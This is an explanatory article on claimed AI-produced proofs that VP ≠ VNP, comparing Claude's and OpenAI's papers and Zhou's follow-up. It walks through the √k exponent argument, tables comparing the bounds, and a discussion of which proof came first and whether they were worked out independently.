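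Brand and colleagues also have a version for a fixed number of legs. If the rule held for tensors with 64 legs, the permanent would have circuits of size about 2^(n/2), whereas the best known have size about 2ⁿ. The four-cycle breaks the rule with only four legs, so this approach can't produce faster circuits. That alone doesn't prove VP ≠ VNP, because small circuits could exist for other reasons. The proof also has to show that the exponents are unbounded, which Brand and colleagues considered difficult. Their upper bound on the exponents was about k/2 + 1, and Zhou's upper bound shows that the exponents grow more slowly than linearly.

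### Why unbounded exponents separate VP from VNP

Suppose that VP = VNP.

1. For every N, choose the graph state sum in N variables that needs the largest circuit. These polynomials form a family in VNP, whatever graphs they come from, because a state sum in N variables has a VNP description of size order N log N.
2. By assumption the family is also in VP. So there is a fixed power d such that, for large N, every graph state sum in N variables has a circuit with at most N^d gates.
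3. Take any graph tensor T with k legs and at most n indices on each. Its b-th Kronecker power comes from the same graph with more labels, and has at most k·n^b variables. For large b, it therefore has a circuit with at most k^d·n^(bd) gates.
4. The b-th root of this number is k^(d/b)·n^d, which tends to n^d as b grows. So C̃(T) is at most n^d, and the exponent of T is at most d.
5. The same d works for every k, so g_k is at most d for all k. But g_k has order at least √k, which is a contradiction.

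Step 1 needs a description whose length depends only on N. If the length were N^k, for example, the power in step 2 would depend on k, and growing exponents wouldn't lead to a contradiction.

Zhou runs the argument in the other direction. For each d, he picks a graph tensor with exponent greater than 2d and raises it to a high enough power that the factor k no longer matters. The result is a state sum that needs more than N^d gates. A family containing one such polynomial for each d is in VNP but not in VP. A lower bound has already shown that each polynomial is hard, so the construction doesn't go through a list of circuits, although choosing a separate polynomial for each power of N is a little like diagonalization.

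### The proof of the √k bound

The proof uses the estimate from the section on prices and places the two ends of each edge at opposite points u and −u. If each label has w bits, the logarithm of the circuit size is at least w times the length of a sum of unit vectors, minus an error. The sum has one vector for each edge that crosses some balanced cut, and that vector points to the edge's end on one chosen side of the cut. For a fixed graph, the error grows only like √w, so it is negligible for large w.

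With perpendicular vectors, the method would give an exponent of only about 1/2 for the complete graph, less than the trivial lower bound of 1. A cut with a vertices on one side crosses a(k − a) edges, so the sum has length √(a(k − a)), which is at most k/2. But each leg has k − 1 edges and hence w(k − 1) bits.

Zhou therefore lets the vectors overlap. Each vertex i gets a unit vector vᵢ perpendicular to those of all the other vertices, and the edge between i and j gets

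(vᵢ − vⱼ)/√2.

Edges that leave the same vertex now point partly in the same direction, so they reinforce each other. If A is the side with a vertices, the sum over the crossing edges is

((k − a)·Σ vᵢ − a·Σ vⱼ)/√2,

where i runs over A and j over the other vertices. Its squared length is

(a(k − a)² + (k − a)a²)/2 = k·a(k − a)/2,

which is k/2 times what perpendicular vectors give. A balanced cut has at least k/3 vertices on each side, so a(k − a) is smallest at a = k/3. When k is divisible by 3, the length is therefore at least k^(3/2)/3. Dividing by k − 1 gives

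g_k ≥ k^(3/2)/(3(k − 1)) > √k/3.

In the complete graph on 36 vertices, for instance, the most lopsided balanced cuts have 12 vertices on one side and cross 288 edges. The vectors add up to a length of about 17 if they are perpendicular and 72 if they are Zhou's. Dividing by 35, the number of edges at each vertex, gives exponents of about 0.49 and 2.06. Since the second exponent is greater than 2, this graph already rules out circuits of size N² for all state sums. With 900 vertices, the exponent from Zhou's vectors exceeds 10.

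No other choice of unit vectors improves the result for the complete graph. Zhou proves this by averaging over all sets of k/3 vertices, which shows that for any choice of vectors, at least one such set has a sum whose length is no greater than his vectors give. Any improvement would require a different graph, a different placement of the edge ends, or another method. The true exponent of the complete graph could still be much larger than order √k.

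### What the proof takes from OpenAI

The proof of the √k bound takes the splitting into balanced parts and the opposite placement of edge ends from OpenAI's "Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy". It takes the Euclidean prices from another OpenAI manuscript of 24 November, "Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors". Zhou credits none of these steps to the 23 November preprint or to Claude's paper. However, he notes that the theorem on Euclidean prices supplies what Claude's paper calls the Flat hypothesis, so the two arguments share at least part of their foundation.

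His own contributions include the overlapping vectors and the result that if the exponents are unbounded, then VP ≠ VNP. He also bounds the error without assuming that the graph has few edges.

The paper's disclosure of AI use explains how it came about so quickly. Before 23 November, Zhou had been directing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to look for spectral points that give better bounds than flattening ranks. He hoped to use one to prove that the matrix multiplication exponent is greater than 2, but didn't find a suitable point. On 25 November he studied OpenAI's new manuscripts and had GPT-6.2 models apply their tools to his earlier questions. GPT-6.2 Sol then wrote the paper under his instructions. I would therefore treat the paper as a second derivation from OpenAI's tools rather than an independent discovery, though it does make the structure of the separation clearer.

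### What it gives for the permanent

The implication by itself gives no explicit bound for the permanent. It fixes the graph before letting the number of labels grow, and the lim sup doesn't determine how many labels are needed before the circuits become large.

For an explicit bound, Zhou goes back to the estimate with its error term and lets the number of vertices and the label length grow together, as described in the section on graph state sums. By completeness, the n × n permanent then needs at least

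exp(c·(log n)^(3/2)/(log log n)^(1/4))

gates over fields of characteristic other than 2. The exponent 3/2 is larger than in either proof of 23 November, so avoiding diagonalization does not weaken the bound here.

The table writes the bounds as powers of n, again with base-2 logarithms and every constant set to 1:

| n | OpenAI, 23 November | Zhou | OpenAI, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁵⁶ | 4 | about 10 | 4 |
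| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 8 | about 34 | about 28 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 16 | 128 | 256 |

The real constants would change these numbers, but OpenAI's second bound eventually overtakes Zhou's whatever they are.

### OpenAI's other two manuscripts on the separation

Besides "VP and VNP are different", Zhou cites two OpenAI manuscripts for separations of Valiant's classes, both dated 24 November.

The manuscript "Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy" separates VF from VBP, and VBP from VNP. VF and VBP are the classes of polynomial families with polynomial-size formulas and polynomial-size algebraic branching programs, respectively.

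The second of these results already follows from VP ≠ VNP, but the first does not, because VF and VBP both lie inside VP. The first result implies that the determinant, which is complete for VBP, has polynomial-size circuits but no polynomial-size formulas. Neither result settles whether VBP equals VP.

"Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent" gives the stronger bound in the last column of the table. It also gives tensors that would close the gap between √k and k/√(log k) if the field does not "admit ports". A field admits ports if there are arbitrarily large graphs, with a bounded number of edges at each vertex, that behave like expanders in every system of prices. In such a graph, if the ends of each edge are close together, then all the vertices are close together on average.

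Over a field with no ports, the manuscript gives explicit tensors with k legs and entries 0 and 1 whose exponents have order k/√(log k). This matches Zhou's upper bound, so both g_k and t_k would have exactly this order. In characteristic 0, the absence of ports follows from a weak form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The algorithms that refuted the original hypothesis are slower than this, so the weak form is still open.

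## Where the OpenAI and Claude proofs agree and differ

Claude's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", has the larger of the two bounds posted on 23 November, with an exponent of 4/3 instead of 5/4.

| | Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on 24 November, Beijing time | 05:43 | 09:30 |
| Lower bound for the permanent | exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) | exp(c·(log n)^(5/4)) |
| The same at n = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, with constants set to 1 | n¹⁶ | n⁸ |
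| Fields for this bound | characteristic other than 2 | characteristic other than 2 |
| Border circuits | no bound reported | bound proved in the paper |
| Length | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean code | about 73,000 lines | about 440,000 lines |

With constants set to 1, Claude's bound exceeds n¹⁰ once log₂ n passes 1,000, and OpenAI's does once log₂ n passes 10,000. The exponent of n in Claude's bound is (log₂ n)^(1/12) times the exponent in OpenAI's, a factor that grows very slowly. It is 2 when log₂ n is 4,096 and reaches 4 only when log₂ n is almost 17 million.

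新智元 mentions border circuits only for OpenAI's proof. The rank part of Claude's proof should also cover them, since a subdeterminant that is 0 for every small nonzero ε is still 0 in the limit. It is less clear whether the diagonalization part covers them. If it doesn't, neither paper's theorem implies the other's.

The shorter paper has six times as much Lean code. This is weak evidence about how difficult the proofs are, because the amount of code also depends on coding style and on how much background has to be formalized first. Having two formalizations makes errors easier to catch. For example, a wrong definition of circuit size would go unnoticed only if both contained it.

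### Claude's argument by cases

As mentioned earlier, Fortnow's description of Claude's method on Computational Complexity has two cases, one for a rank argument and one for diagonalization.

Such a proof works even if nobody knows which case is true. Kannan's theorem about a class slightly above NP is a well-known example:

1. Suppose satisfiability has no circuits of size nᵏ. Then satisfiability itself is the hard problem.
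2. Suppose it does have such circuits. By a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, any fixed number of alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for every", "there is" and so on) can then be reduced to two. Diagonalization constructs a hard problem that seems to need more than two, and the reduction places it in Kannan's class.

In the second case, assuming that satisfiability is easy puts the diagonal problem in the class. Low prices could have the same role in Claude's proof, because they lead to short descriptions that a diagonalization can use.

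Fortnow doesn't say what condition separates the cases, but it may be the Flat hypothesis. Zhou says OpenAI's theorem on Euclidean prices supplies this hypothesis. Geometers call a Euclidean piece of a curved space "flat", so the hypothesis is probably that prices allow Euclidean arrangements of points.

If this condition separates the cases, OpenAI's theorem shows that the rank case always holds. Claude's diagonalization would then handle a case that never occurs, although the proof needed it while nobody knew this. It would also explain why Zhou, who starts from Euclidean prices, doesn't need diagonalization.

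### The stages compared

Both proofs use graph state sums as their hard polynomials. Claude's paper uses expander graphs. OpenAI's preprint may use other graphs, but that would change the parameters more than the method.

Both proofs also measure tensors with spectral prices, but they may use different variants. If both variants obey Strassen's rules for sums, products and restrictions, the difference would be one of form, because the estimates in the section on prices rely mostly on these rules.

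Aaronson sees a compression step in both papers. In Claude's proof, this step is presumably part of the case that ends in diagonalization, because a rank argument does not need short descriptions.

The case split is the most likely difference in substance between the two proofs. Aaronson describes a compression followed by a diagonalization and doesn't mention cases. If he simply left out the rank case, the two proofs have the same outline. But if OpenAI's proof has no rank case, its compression must also work in the situations that case covers, which would make it a considerably different argument.

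OpenAI's "Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent", which came out a day later, has a similar pair of alternatives. As the previous section described, a field without ports has tensors with very large circuit exponents, whereas ports in characteristic 0 would refute the weak form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So either some tensors are very hard or some computations are surprisingly fast, and a diagonalization could use the second possibility. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the preprint also has two cases.

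The diagonalization has the same purpose in both papers, but the two constructions could still differ in detail.

### Where the exponent 4/3 could come from

Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson explains why Claude's exponent is larger. One possible explanation comes from the Euclidean argument in the section on prices. For an expander with k vertices and w bits per label, the logarithm of the circuit size is at least about

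w√k − k√(wδ),

up to constant factors. Here δ is the price of a bit shared by all the edge ends. The first term is larger once w exceeds a constant times kδ. Since log N has order w, a better upper bound on δ allows shorter labels and gives a larger exponent.

The simplest upper bound on δ uses a star of edges that joins one edge end to all the others. This star gives a shared bit, so δ is at most the sum of the distances from that end to the others. There are 3k edge ends, at distances of at most 2, so the sum is at most of order k. The bound doesn't depend on Euclidean geometry.

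With Euclidean prices one can do better. Zhou gives the price of a bit shared by a set of points as

√(2π) · E[max ⟨g, x⟩],

where g is a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates, the maximum is over the points x, and E denotes the average. All the edge ends have length 1, so ⟨g, x⟩ is never greater than the length of g. In 3k/2 dimensions this length is about √(3k/2), so δ has at most order √k.

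The best estimate uses the positions of the edge ends, which are at 1 and −1 on each of the 3k/2 axes. The maximum is therefore the largest absolute value of any coordinate of g, which is only of order √(log k).

For k = 10,000, the star gives an upper bound of about 42,000, the length of g gives 307, and the last estimate gives less than 12. The table shows the effect on the lower bound, leaving out constant factors:

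| Upper bound on δ | Bits per label, and log N | log of the circuit size | Exponent of log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | k² | k^(5/2) | 5/4 |
| √k | k^(3/2) | k² | 4/3 |
| √(log k) | k·√(log k) | k^(3/2)·√(log k) | 3/2, with a small log log loss |

These are the exponents from OpenAI's preprint, Claude's paper and Zhou's paper, in that order. The first row would fit a proof that works with more general prices, and the second would fit one that assumes a Euclidean arrangement in one of its cases. If this explanation is right, Claude's advantage comes from a sharper estimate of one quantity.

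The match could be a coincidence. The calculation uses a theorem that OpenAI published a day after both proofs, and it leaves out diagonalization. A proof by cases is also only as strong as its weaker case, so either exponent could instead come from balancing the two cases.

### Similar techniques or different routes

Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar. 新智元 reports that the two companies' proofs differ in their methods, lengths and bounds. It gives figures for the lengths and bounds but doesn't say how the methods differ. 张 says the proofs share some ideas and differ at some key points, but doesn't name those points.

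The more technical evidence supports Aaronson. Zhou groups the two papers by their polynomials, and he credits his tools to the proofs of 23 November and OpenAI's seven manuscripts of the following day. The bounds differ, but if the calculation above is right, that doesn't require different methods. The strongest reason to say the proofs take two routes would be a preprint without a rank case.

The expert comments 张 relays from New Scientist discuss the advance as a whole and don't compare the proofs. Gur called the results a powerful tool for studying how hard computational problems are, but said researchers still have to find out how widely it applies. Ben Livshits of Imperial College London said that AI can now do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its long-term effect on science deserves careful thought.

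### Priority and independence

Anthropic published first, but OpenAI states in its release notes that it obtained the result on 6 November, 17 days earlier. 新智元 points out that OpenAI gave no evidence for this date. In its README, OpenAI leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research model of Claude found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof, while Anthropic researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model. Neither company has said how long its model worked on the problem.

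The Czech news site Root.cz describes the proofs as independently worked out (miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*). Claude's paper can't have drawn on OpenAI's published preprint, which came out later. OpenAI could have read Claude's paper in the almost four hours before its own preprint came out, and these models work fast enough that the short interval doesn't rule out borrowing. For example, the first version of Zhou's paper is dated only three days after he studied OpenAI's new manuscripts.

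The preprint's content is better evidence. Its exponent is smaller than the one in Claude's proof, and someone adapting that proof would have had little reason to publish a smaller one. OpenAI also released the seven manuscripts the next day, which suggests that it had been working on these methods for some time. Most likely, OpenAI had a proof ready, or nearly ready, and posted it because Anthropic had just published. Quanta Magazine says AI companies are racing to solve famous problems and are particularly keen on P versus NP, which would give both OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to work on Valiant's conjecture and to publish quickly.

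### The earlier work they had in common

The two models had much of the same material to build on, even without seeing each other's proofs. Both companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. OpenAI released its manuscript on 26 October, and Claude's preprint, "A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT", is dated the following day. Zhou attributes the same "crossing method" to both.

These algorithms are closely related to graph state sums. Take the formula

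(x or y) and (not x or y).

Draw one vertex for each clause and join them by two edges, one labelled with the value of x and the other with the value of y. At each vertex, set a variable to 1 if its labels satisfy the clause and to 0 otherwise. The first clause fails only for x = y = 0, and the second only for x = 1, y = 0. The state sum is therefore

0·1 + 1·0 + 1·1 + 1·1 = 2,

the number of ways to make the formula true.

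Larger formulas work similarly, with extra edges that keep the copies of a variable equal. For a graph with s such edges and a bounded number at each vertex, trying all labellings takes about 2ˢ steps. OpenAI's October theorem reduces the exponent to order s/√(log s). So a month before the November proofs, both companies had new methods for computing sums over labellings quickly. Proving Valiant's conjecture requires a limit on how quickly one can compute such sums when the entries are variables.

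Other parts of the approach were public too, including OpenAI's October bound for matrix multiplication and the work of Brand and colleagues on the circuit size of tensors. Zhou lists ten works that extended or simplified OpenAI's bound. So it is not very surprising that two models arrived at similar proofs.

Claude's paper also cites OpenAI directly. According to 新智元, it has more than a hundred references, and one of the most recent is an OpenAI manuscript. 新智元 doesn't name it, but it cannot be the preprint or any of the seven manuscripts of 24 November, which were not yet public. The main candidates are:

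- "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false", released on 26 October.
- "An upper bound of 9/4 for the matrix multiplication exponent", released on 6 October.
- "A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound", which was in OpenAI's repository by 7 October.

The first of these is the best guess because the oldest reference in Claude's paper is a 1918 work by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan, presumably their paper on partitions. A partition is a way of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. For example, 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

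Zhou also cites that paper, and his version of the crossing method uses Schur bases, which are indexed by partitions. Claude's proof may therefore reuse the method from its 3-SAT algorithm, perhaps for the compression step. In that case it would be natural to cite OpenAI's paper on the same problem. But it would also be natural to cite the cubic bound in a survey of earlier results on the permanent. None of the three would show that Claude had access to OpenAI's unpublished work.
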